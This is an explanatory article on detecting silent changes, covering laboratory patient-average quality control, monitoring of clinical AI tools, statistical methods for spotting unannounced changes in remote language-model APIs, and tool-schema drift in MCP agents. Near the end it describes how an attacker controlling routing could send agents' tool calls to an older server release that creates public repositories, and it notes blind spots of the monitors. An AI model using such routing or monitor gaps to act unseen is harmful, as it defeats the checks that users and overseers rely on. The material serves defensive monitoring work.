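The choice of trimming limits can greatly change the false alarm rate. Dong and colleagues ran patient averages at a laboratory in Xi'an and compared trimming limits from a commercial AI platform with limits from a standard statistical method. For cholesterol, the platform's limits kept results between 2.84 and 5.87 millimoles per litre, and the standard method's limits kept those between 2.79 and 6.4. With *λ* = 0.02, the false alarm rate was zero with the platform's limits and 22% with the standard method's.

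The same laboratory found real faults this way, including several changes of reagent lot and a substitute brand that staff used when a delivery was late. In one case, a cholesterol reagent had been open too long because the laboratory had few samples. The patients' average triggered an alarm on 19 September 2022, three days before the controls showed a clear bias. The warning may have been shorter than three days, because the paper also gives 22 September as the day the problem began.

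### How many patients before the alarm

The usual measure of such a system is the number of patients who get a wrong result before the alarm. For the invented blood value, suppose the laboratory averages results in separate blocks of 100 patients. The standard error is 6/√100 = 0.6, so limits at three standard errors lie at 38.2 and 41.8. After the new reagent lot adds 2, block averages scatter around 42, and 63% of them exceed 41.8. The alarm therefore takes an average of 1/0.63 = 1.59 blocks, or 159 patients. About 11 of them test positive only because of the shift.

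In general, if *p* is the chance that one block raises the alarm, the expected number of patients is *N*/*p*, where

*p* = P(*Z* > 3 − shift × √*N*/SD)

and *Z* is a standard normal variable. The table assumes that the shift begins at the start of a block.

| Block size | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 4 | Patients between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,458 | 192 | 52 | 18,500 |
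| 100 | 1,096 | 159 | 100 | 37,000 |
| 200 | 769 | 209 | 200 | 74,000 |

No block size is best for every shift. Blocks of 50 catch a large shift soonest because they fill quickly. But they are the worst choice for a small shift, which is lost in the noise when the average covers so few results, and they give false alarms most often. A laboratory therefore has to decide which shift would do harm, as it does when it tests a new lot, before it chooses the block size.

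With a true moving average, the laboratory recalculates the average after every patient, so it doesn't have to wait for a block to fill. But it also checks the average against the limits far more often, so the limits have to be wider to keep false alarms equally rare.

The patients' average detects a change sooner than controls do only if the laboratory is busy enough. In this example the controls took four days, so the patients' average is faster if the laboratory tests more than about 40 people a day. At 10 people a day, it would take 16 days. Lorde and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for rarely ordered tests, and they would still run controls after maintenance or calibration.

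### When the patients change

Suppose a clinic whose patients' results average 50 starts sending samples, and these soon make up a fifth of the total. The overall average rises to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 50 = 42, as it did with the new reagent lot. The alarm goes off about as quickly, although every result is correct.

*From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) lists patients' ages, referrals, the season, the share of inpatients and doctors' ordering habits among the factors that can shift the average. False alarms add up quickly in a large laboratory. Dong and colleagues cite an estimate that an alarm rate of 1% would mean 30 alarms a day, more than staff could handle.

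One remedy is to compare each result with what the laboratory would expect for that kind of patient. Lorde and colleagues describe work by Duan and others, who adjusted results for sex, department, diagnosis and whether the patient was staying in hospital. For a creatinine bias equal to the largest error allowed, the average number of patients affected before detection fell from about 200 to 56. For sodium it fell less, from 83 to 57.

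Sampson and others predicted each of 14 chemistry results from the other 13 in the same sample, the time, and the day of the week. Their method found simulated errors within 7 to 80 samples. A fault affecting many tests at once, such as wrongly diluted samples, could be partly hidden because it would shift the predictions along with the results.

Each patient's new result can also be compared with their own earlier one. Yilmaz, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, track the share of patients whose result has changed since their last test by more than normal biological variation would explain. Sick patients from a new clinic would not change this share much if their values were stable, but the method only works for patients who are tested more than once.

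Even a good alarm is only a reason to investigate. Westgard describes a ten-month trial in which a hospital tracked moving averages for 16 tests. After an alarm, staff ran the control samples and compared results from four patients' samples.

### From 600 samples to 20

The largest improvement on record comes from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Traceable machine learning real-time quality control based on patient data*. They collected 1,195,000 results for each of five common tests from one hospital in Beijing. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the first 80% to distinguish original results from copies they had multiplied by a fixed factor.

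The remaining results formed 200 virtual days of 1,150 results each. Each day began with 150 unaltered results, followed by 1,000 with an added bias. The hardest case was a "critical" bias of a quarter of the substance's natural variation, or 1.3% for albumin and 12% for the liver enzyme ALT. To detect this bias, four conventional averaging methods needed about 600 patient samples on average, while the random forest needed 20.

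The figure of 600 depends partly on the researchers' decision to count 1,100 samples whenever a method failed to detect a bias all day. An average of 600 could therefore mean that a method detected the bias after 100 samples on half the days and missed it on the other half.

The figure of 20 is harder to explain. An average of 20 results scatters by 1/√20, or 22%, of the spread between single results, so a shift of 25% of that spread is barely larger than the noise. In the worked example, a bigger shift took 159 patients to detect. The random forest may have recognised something other than a change in level. For instance, if an analyser reports albumin to one decimal place, multiplying a result by 1.013 produces extra decimal places that no genuine result would have, and the paper's description of the procedure doesn't mention rounding. The biases were also all artificial and of the same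 kind as those in the training data.

A September 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis*, still cites the drop from 600 to 20 but notes that direct comparisons with conventional quality control have only recently begun. Newer results suggest that a reduction of about half is more realistic than one of 97%. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report a comparison on six tumour markers in which a neural network reduced the number of affected patients by an average of 62%, with false alarms held at 0.1%. According to Lorde and colleagues, the group behind the 600-to-20 study also trained a model on data from eight hospitals and tested it on three others, where it beat plain averaging for most tests but did slightly worse for the red blood cell count.

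### Watching an AI system's inputs, scores and actions

An AI system also produces a stream of numbers that a team can chart, but few teams seem to plan to do so. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator had a plan for surveillance after release.

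The simplest number to monitor is how often the system runs. The Mayo Clinic uses 17 of its own image-analysis algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the weekly count for one of them, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, fell to zero. The algorithm still worked, but somebody had changed the text that describes a type of scan, and the software that forwards scans to the algorithm no longer recognised that type. The team noticed from a control chart and a weekly email listing the counts. Before it began this monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from the radiologists who were waiting for them.

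The Mayo team checks the inputs themselves for new categories, such as an unfamiliar scanner model, and for values outside the range seen before. It also compares whole distributions, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the point where the shares of old and new values below it differ most. For the invented blood value, that point is 41, with 57% of old results below it and 43% of new ones.

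With enough data, a significance test flags differences too small to matter. Given 100,000 cases before and after, a gap of 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant. A team that tests 50 inputs daily at the usual 5% level can expect two or three false alarms a day. It makes more sense to set a limit on the size of the gap.

Scores and action rates are closer to what patients experience. In the breast-screening case, anyone charting the share of women recalled would have seen it triple. But a yes or no carries less information than the number behind it, so a change takes longer to detect. In the worked example, the share of positives rises from 9.1% to 15.9%. A chart of that share in blocks of 100, again with limits at three standard errors, needs roughly 300 patients to raise an alarm, about twice as many as a chart of the average blood value. The chart of positives is still worth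 having because it catches changes in the threshold or the model, which a chart of the blood value cannot.

### Chest X-rays without outcome labels

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring method that doesn't require knowing whether the AI was right. They ran stored chest X-rays from two NHS trusts through two commercial AI products to simulate live use.

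The researchers monitored the inputs by having another model turn each image into a list of numbers, then flagging images whose numbers were far from those of the rest. They flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust. About 90% of the flagged X-rays had a real quality problem, most often a badly positioned patient.

To monitor the outputs, the researchers estimated the chance that the AI would report each finding, given the patient's age and sex, and charted a running score of the evidence that the odds had doubled. If the expected chance is 10%, doubled odds would raise it to 18.2%. A positive report would then be 1.82 times as likely, so it adds ln 1.82, or 0.60, to the score. A negative report would be 0.91 times as likely, so it subtracts 0.10. While nothing has changed, the small deductions outweigh the occasional gains and the score stays near zero. After a real change, it climbs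 until it crosses a limit. The researchers set this limit by simulation so that about 5% of charts would give a false alarm. A second chart for each finding looked for a halving of the odds.

Most findings stayed stable. One product began to report a type of lung shadow more often and two features of the aorta less often, and the other reported more masses in the middle of the chest. Neither supplier updated its product during the study, so a new model version cannot be the cause. The patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. The changes could also be due to chance, since 40 charts with a 5% false alarm rate would produce two false alarms on average, and the researchers didn't correct for this.

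At the second trust, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted them, so the researchers could not analyse inputs or outputs there. A hospital that learned of a silent change two months later would be in the same position.

### Text that changes in unforeseen ways

A chart tracks a number, and with text it is hard to know in advance which number to track. A team that charts the length of clinical notes will miss a change in how the notes describe medication.

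In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the monitor choose what to track as it runs. The monitor bets that the notes have changed. Before each new note arrives, it picks a feature that seems to have become more common and stakes part of its money on the note containing it. The payout depends on how common the feature was in an earlier set of reference notes.

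Suppose 30% of the reference notes are short, and the monitor bets that the next one will be short too. If it is, the stake grows by 0.5 × (1 − 0.3), or 35%. If not, it shrinks by 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. As long as 30% of notes are short, the average gain is 0.3 × 35% − 0.7 × 15% = 0, so no strategy makes money in the long run. If 80% of new notes are short, the average gain is 25% per note, and the winnings soon pass the alarm limit. The monitor can switch features at any time without causing extra false alarms, as long as it chooses each feature before seeing the next note. The guarantee strictly requires a very large reference set, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments.

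The researchers tried this at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI "scribe" drafts notes that doctors then edit. They note that such products are often updated without notice. For the test, they used notes from the 60 days before and after an update whose date they knew. Monitors that selected features automatically detected the update much sooner than those with a fixed measure.

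One version also described the changes in words: doctors were making fewer edits to restructure the draft or cut unnecessary text, which matched what the hospital's rheumatologists reported. This update seems to have been an improvement, but it would still have triggered the alarm.

### Stable ranking, rising alerts

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, show why a team shouldn't rely on one measure. They built three models at each of two German hospitals, to predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury, then ran them on records from later years. The AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, didn't change significantly for any of the six models.

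At one hospital, however, alerts became steadily more frequent. These are the figures for sepsis there:

| Year | Patients with sepsis | Patients with an alert | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.67% | 11.86% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.49% | 13.12% | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.24% | 14.65% | 0.955 |
| 2021 | 1.66% | 17.17% | 0.956 |

In 2021, 53 more patients per thousand had an alert than in 2018, but the same number had sepsis. The predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium also matched the outcomes less closely. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that the models produced more alerts because patient records had come to contain more observations, which would make the cause an upstream change in record-keeping. But records also grew at the other hospital, where the alert rate stayed flat, so this can't be the whole explanation.

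The researchers found no significant loss of clinical usefulness, but this result depends on how much false alerts count in their measure, net benefit. At the sepsis threshold of 2.67%, about 36 false alerts count the same as one missed case, so the 53 extra alerts count as little more than one missed case. The nurses who answer the alerts might weigh them differently. The paper mentions another hospital that shut down its sepsis model after the alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic.

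### Waiting for outcomes

Checking whether a system is still right requires comparing its predictions with outcomes. An Amsterdam hospital ran a model in its records system for a year from October 2021 to predict whether blood cultures would grow bacteria, without showing doctors the output. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) compared the model's predictions with the cultures from 3,035 emergency visits and plotted the monthly results on control charts.

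The model's performance stayed within its limits all year, but the share of patients admitted to hospital fell below its limit, probably because the hospital was relaxing its COVID-19 rules. An alarm based only on that share would have sent the team looking for a fault that the performance charts did not show.

Those charts could have missed a moderate fault, though. Each month had only about 250 visits and 34 positive cultures, so the measures varied widely from month to month. The monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, and even the lowest value counted as normal variation. The team also charted the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which ranged from 0.076 to 0.114. If every prediction from a well-calibrated model became 5 percentage points too high, this score would rise by only 0.05², or 0.0025.

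A direct test of calibration does better. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) sorts patients into fixed groups by predicted risk and compares expected with actual events in each. In simulations, the test detected a model with moderately exaggerated predictions 99% of the time after 2,000 patients. The team has to restart the count every month or quarter, because years of good results would otherwise dilute a recent problem. With 50 patients a day and outcomes that take a month to arrive, collecting results for 2,000 patients takes 70 days.

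Outcomes can be misleading as well as late. A patient who gets early treatment because of a sepsis alert may never develop sepsis, which makes the alert look false. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting drug sales, warns that a forecast can look accurate only because some sales figures haven't come in yet. It also notes that a change in inputs does not prove that predictions have got worse, nor do steady inputs prove that they are still good.

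The next table shows how four invented changes would appear to a team that charts all these signals. The team's model predicts a disease from the blood value and some other fields.

| What happened | Inputs | Alert rate | Illness among patients with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new reagent lot reads too high | Rise | Rises | Less common than before |
| Sicker patients arrive | Rise | Rises | About as before |
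| A field that the model hardly uses changes its unit | Jump | As before | As before |
| A new treatment lowers the risk at every blood value | As before | As before | Less common than before |

In the first two cases, the inputs and the alert rate don't reveal the change, and outcomes take weeks to arrive. Expert review of a sample of recent cases can reveal it sooner. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends this alongside a fixed set of reference cases, which can show that a system has changed but not how reliable it is on current patients. The sample should include cases in which the system raised no alert, since those are the only cases where missed patients appear. If 5% of answers are normally wrong and a silent change raises this to 15%, reviewers who check 50 cases a week can expect to find two or three errors a week before the change and seven or eight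 after it.

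## Detecting unannounced changes in a remote model

The provider of a remote model can replace it, compress it, add hidden instructions or move it to other machines, and the customer sees only the text it returns. A chart of real cases may reveal a large change, but real requests differ from day to day. Repeating the same request removes that source of variation.

A dated version of a model is supposed to stay the same, but customers have no practical way to check, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025). A provider might switch to a lighter model at busy times, or alter the model after someone finds a way round its safety rules. On three occasions in 2025, the model Grok ran on the social network X with altered hidden instructions. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

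The subject drew attention in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released months apart. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as measurable shifts in accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour. Because the versions were openly different, the study showed how much an update can change but did not show how to detect a silent one. Its method also took thousands of queries. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

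### Why identical requests get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(*i*) = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature, *T*, controls how random the answers are. As *T* falls towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring token.

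A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. A server processes many customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size can affect the order in which the chips add numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. Consecutive requests may also run on different kinds of chip. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around their averages.

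One changed answer is weak evidence that the model has changed, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The customer has to find out whether the new answers differ from the old ones by more than the old ones differ from each other.

### One letter and one token

Some endpoints return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 50% becomes −0.69. Log-probability tracking uses these numbers and ignores the text:

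1. Send the letter "x" and request one token of output with its log-probabilities.
2. Do this *N* times in each of two periods.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest value in that list, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log-probability within each period.
5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all *n* tokens.
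6. Pool the replies from both periods, split them at random into two equal groups, and calculate the same number again. Repeat this many times.

The number from step 5 is the test statistic:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ |*ā*₁(*i*) − *ā*₂(*i*)|

The p-value is the share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one. If nothing has changed, the date of a reply carries no information, so the real split should look like a random one.

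Here is an invented case with three replies in each period and only two tokens.

| Token | Last week | This week | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.58, −0.60, −0.62 | 0.10 |
| "The" | −1.18, −1.20, −1.22 | −0.98, −1.00, −1.02 | 0.20 |

*S* is (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. There are 20 ways to split six replies into two groups of three. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a value as high as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With three replies per period, the p-value can never be lower than this, however large the change. Ten replies per period allow 184,756 splits, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00001.

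A customer who saw only text would struggle to detect this fall in the probability of "Hello" from 61% to 55%. By the same kind of calculation as for reagent lots, the customer would need about 1,500 replies from each period to have a 90% chance of noticing it.

### How small a change it can detect

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five open models and 58 altered copies of each. They trained some copies a little further ("fine-tuning"), added random noise to others, and deleted some of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from the rest. They compared log-probability tracking with two text-only methods. One asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other compares 50-token answers to 25 prompts. The AUC in the table is the chance that a method's statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one.

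| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The 95% ranges for the top two methods overlap widely (0.864–0.958 and 0.802–0.944), so the gain in overall accuracy is uncertain, but the difference in cost is very large. The prices are for GPT-4.1 and cover one reply per prompt per hour. Each benchmark test used ten replies from each side, so a customer on this budget would need ten hours after a change to collect enough replies.

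Log-probability tracking was much better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions required the deletion of one in 16 and the comparison of longer answers required the deletion of half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All the methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, because it changes the weights far less. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. The largest of the five models had 8 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models.

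### Four months of monitoring 189 endpoints

The researchers then queried 189 commercial endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. They did not know when real changes occurred, so they set a cautious alarm rule. Each hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them and flagged a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

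An *S* of 1.0 means the typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7. The hypothetical case above, with an *S* of 0.15, would have gone undetected. The field study therefore does not show how often providers make changes as small as those in the benchmark.

The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 also appeared on a paid endpoint for the same model, so they count twice. The rule flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models.

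Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Chauvin and colleagues find this notable because users might expect such models to be more stable. Most of the monitored endpoints belonged to companies that host open models, which explains part of the imbalance. Publishing a model's weights also does not prevent changes to the software that runs it.

When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a particular change, so the study has no measured false-alarm rate.

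The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token request there but not on OpenAI's own service.

### Prompts on which two answers are nearly tied

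*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that detects changes without log-probabilities. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two possible next tokens have almost the same score.

If two tokens are exactly tied, each comes up half the time at any temperature. If an update then raises one token's score by 0.05, its probability rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%, at 0.01. At the lower temperature, answers that used to vary are now almost always the same. If one token had led by a full point before the update, the low-temperature answer would have been the same before and after. Chauvin and colleagues prove in general that as the temperature falls to zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for tied tokens and shrinks to zero when one token has the highest score.

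Rounding and noise from batching make exact ties for the most likely token common in practice, though in theory they should almost never occur. To find them, the customer sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those whose answers differ. The researchers kept five such prompts per endpoint and recorded 50 answers to each as a reference. At each later check, they sent each of the five prompts three times.

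When a prompt has two equally likely answers, three responses agree by chance 25% of the time, so testing a single prompt would give far too many false alarms. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is only about 0.1%. On a similar benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at that price and cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. When the change was a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87.

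In a field test, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the reference for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this rule. One of these changes appears in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model. A customer who did not read the changelog would have kept requesting the model by its old name.

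Some endpoints have no usable border inputs. In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found at least one border input on 78% of them. The search failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first visible word came too late. The researchers also left out expensive endpoints, so the results provide little evidence of how well B3IT would work on the most capable models.

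### Evidence that builds up over time

Leshin and colleagues use the same prompts for every endpoint. Their system, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests and turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. The full set of answers is the endpoint's fingerprint. For each prompt, the system compares an old fingerprint with a new one through the energy distance:

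*E* = 2 × (average distance between an old and a new answer) − (average distance among old answers) − (average distance among new answers)

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and *E* is near zero. If answers within each set lie 4 apart on average but old answers lie 5 from new ones, *E* is (2 × 5) − 4 − 4 = 2. The system sums *E* over all prompts and gets a p-value by shuffling, as in log-probability tracking.

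The system takes a new fingerprint every few hours and compares it with the same baseline each time. It combines the p-values in much the same way as the betting monitor for clinical notes. One standard conversion turns a p-value into a payout of 1/(2√*p*) per unit staked, so a p-value of 0.04 pays 2.5. One such result would not be convincing, but four in a row would multiply the stake by about 39. Multiplying the payouts assumes that each bet is fair given the earlier ones. A shared baseline can break that assumption, because an odd baseline makes every later comparison look odd too.

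In a test on the researchers' own server, the system detected separate changes to the model family, version, serving software and numerical precision, each at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each change raised only one alarm, but five changes are too few to estimate an error rate.

The strongest confirmation came from Parasail, a provider that hosts the open model Kimi K2. The system flagged a change there in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

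### Choosing a method

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method suited to customers who buy access through a reseller. The test sends a model five simple prompts, such as a request to pick a random number, 50 times each. Models give some answers more often than others, so the proportions help to identify the model. The test compares these proportions with those in 1,000 stored answers per prompt from a trusted endpoint. For four models examined closely, it made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time.

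That average covers 15 substitute models for every genuine one, so false alarms barely affect it. The test's nominal false alarm rate is 5%, which is too high for hourly use without a stricter limit.

| Method | What the endpoint must return | Set-up | Requests per check | Hourly checks for a year | Smallest change caught in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities | None | 1 | $0.14 | One step of fine-tuning |
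| B3IT | Text at a very low temperature | A search for border inputs | 15 | $2.20 | One step of fine-tuning |
| Fingerprints | Text | 800 requests | 800 | About $630 | A temperature cut of 0.1 |
| Choice questions | Text | 5,000 requests | 250 | $26–$420 | A different model |

The $630 is a rough estimate that assumes GPT-4.1 prices and requests of 10 input tokens and 5 output tokens. Normal use, with a fingerprint every few hours, would cost a fraction of that. The range for choice questions covers four models with different prices.

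If an endpoint returns log-probabilities, a test that uses them is usually the best place to start. If it returns only text, B3IT is the cheapest option, but the customer may have to find new border inputs after every change because the old ones may no longer produce ties. A fixed set of prompts avoids this and allows comparisons between endpoints as well as over time.

### Comparing hosts of the same model

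Several companies often host the same open-weight model, and some developers now publish tests for these hosts. The most similar laboratory practice is external quality assessment, in which many laboratories measure the same sample.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, began its scheme after users complained about tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those of the company's own service. It measures whether the model calls a tool on the same requests, and whether the calls follow the required format. The measure of agreement, *F*₁, combines precision (the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made) with recall (the share of the official service's calls that the host also made):

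*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Moonshot AI first ran its own service several times to measure the ordinary variation. For one version of the model, the official service agreed with itself only 84% on average and 82.7% at worst, so the company set the pass mark at 80%. These are some of the results from November 2025:

| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls | Calls in the correct format |
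|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | Pass | 1,365 | 100% |
| Together | Pass | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84% |

An agent using the model through Nebius would have called tools about half as often as one using the official service. Through Together, it would have called them about as often as it should, but more than a quarter of the calls would have had the wrong format.

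Four hosts, including Together, scored 72–73% on format. The open-source programs vLLM and SGLang, which many companies use to run models, scored 76% and 73% in the same test. This suggests a shared fault in the software rather than four separate ones. A few weeks before the test, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* had recommended versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the files that arrange a conversation in the form a model expects.

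The scheme might have missed such a fault if it had used the hosts' consensus as its target, just as laboratories that share a bad reagent can all get good reports. Leshin and colleagues' comparison between hosts has this weakness. It measures how far each host's fingerprint is from all the others, so it finds outliers but not a shift that affects every host. Moonshot AI's target avoids this problem, but the developer is then both organiser and competitor.

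Other developers have followed. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called for conformance tests, and then learned that OpenAI had published a compatibility test for hosts of its open model gpt-oss. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also offers a test for hosts, which EvalScope's *MiniMax-Vendor-Verifier* adapts for three versions of MiniMax's M2 model. Moonshot AI has since widened its own tests. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six, including mathematical tests with long answers, which can expose faults that don't appear in short ones. Running the six tests one after another took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

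In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, started an independent scheme for comparing hosts. It runs the official weights on its own machines and reports each host's score as a percentage of that reference. The tests cover tool calls, hard scientific questions and long documents. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning, and the worst of them scored half the reference score or less on the hard scientific questions.

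For a newer model, the hosts' scores were much closer. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API 服务商基准测试与分析* (2026), a comparison page in Chinese, lists 11 hosts with scores between 95% and 101%. A host can change its software the day after a test, and Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* stresses that such results are dated snapshots.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm from one of these monitors does not mean the answers have got worse. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues found DeepInfra the least stable host of Kimi K2, with nearly every fingerprint raising an alarm. In the same month, DeepInfra passed Moonshot AI's test for the same version of the model, with all 1,365 tool calls in the correct format. Its answers may have varied because it spread requests over different machines, but its tool calls did not seem to get worse. Another alarm, in the 189-endpoint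 study, probably came only from a change in how the software converted tokens into text, since the probabilities had stayed the same. Miao and colleagues found that a changed setting could trigger their test even when the model was the right one.

A monitor that detects no change does not prove that the service is unchanged. In the paper on log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues accept that a one-token request would miss a change that only shortens answers, but they consider such changes rare. The results for GLM-5.2 count against this, because limits on length did the most damage there. A one-token request would look normal on a host that cuts off every long answer or has a fault in the code that formats tool calls. The letter "x" costs little to send and is sensitive to change, but it may not respond as real requests do, just as a control sample that isn't commutable may not respond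 as patient samples do.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change, since even a harmless one can stop researchers from reproducing a result. A hospital needs to know more than that. If it uses a remote model to list the drugs in referral letters, it has to find out whether the lists are still right. An alarm should therefore start a test on the hospital's own task:

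1. Repeat the check to rule out a passing fault.
2. Send the model a stored set of letters whose correct lists the pharmacists have agreed.
3. Compare the errors with those of the old model, and look separately at the ones that could harm a patient.
4. Until the result is in, have a person check the lists or switch to another model that has passed the same test.

For step 3, the hospital needs stored answers from when the system worked, because the old model may no longer be available when the alarm sounds. If the old model got 95% of lists right, the hospital needs roughly 580 letters for each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall to 90%. Comparing the two versions' answers to the same letters can reduce that number.

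If alarms occur at the rate found in the 189-endpoint study, the hospital would run this test in response to one about once a year per endpoint, which is practical even if the test takes a day. The hospital should also run it on a fixed schedule, perhaps monthly, to catch the changes that a one-token request misses.

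## Whether an AI agent notices that a tool has changed

An agent can miss a change in a tool even though it reads every result the tool returns. In experiments, agents have noticed error messages far more reliably than wrong values. Some changes also take effect at a point in the process that the agent cannot see.

### How an agent's request reaches a tool

An agent's model does not run tools itself. Under MCP, a call goes through these steps:

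1. The host, the program that runs the agent, asks a tool server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a name, a description and a list of arguments for each tool, and the host passes them to the model.
3. The model writes a call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments. It may leave out optional arguments.
4. The host may hold the call, for instance until a user approves it.
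5. The host or a router picks a running copy of the server, and that copy carries out the call.

An ordinary tool call does not record which version of the tool's description the model read. When MCP programs connect, they agree only on a version of the communication rules. If the server changes between steps 2 and 5, the model has no way to find out. Kim and Kang call this failure "schema-epoch drift".

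In their GitHub example, a call written for release 1.4.0 omits the privacy field, so it creates a public repository when it reaches release 1.3.0. The changed default in Microsoft's Azure tool can cause the same failure. Kim and Kang sent the same 30 requests to the tool's old and new releases. None of the requests specified whether to allow public network access, and every one would have kept it off under the newer release and turned it on under the older one.

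A tool's behaviour can also change while its description stays the same. One server for the version-control program Git has a tool that shows how files have changed. The November 2025 release passed one argument to Git as a command option, and Git then created a file. The December release refused the same argument, although the relevant description had not changed. In another case, an agent asked OpenClaw, an agent system, for the tasks in an empty session. After a reconnection, the request went to a different session and returned that session's task.

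Ordinary updates and rollbacks can cause such mismatches, and an attacker who controlled the routing could cause them on purpose. In one test, a model wrote a call from a stored description of release 1.4 of GitHub's server. Kubernetes, a common system for running server software, then used its default update procedure to replace all four copies of the server with release 1.3. The address and the tool's name stayed the same, and every waiting call would have created a public repository.

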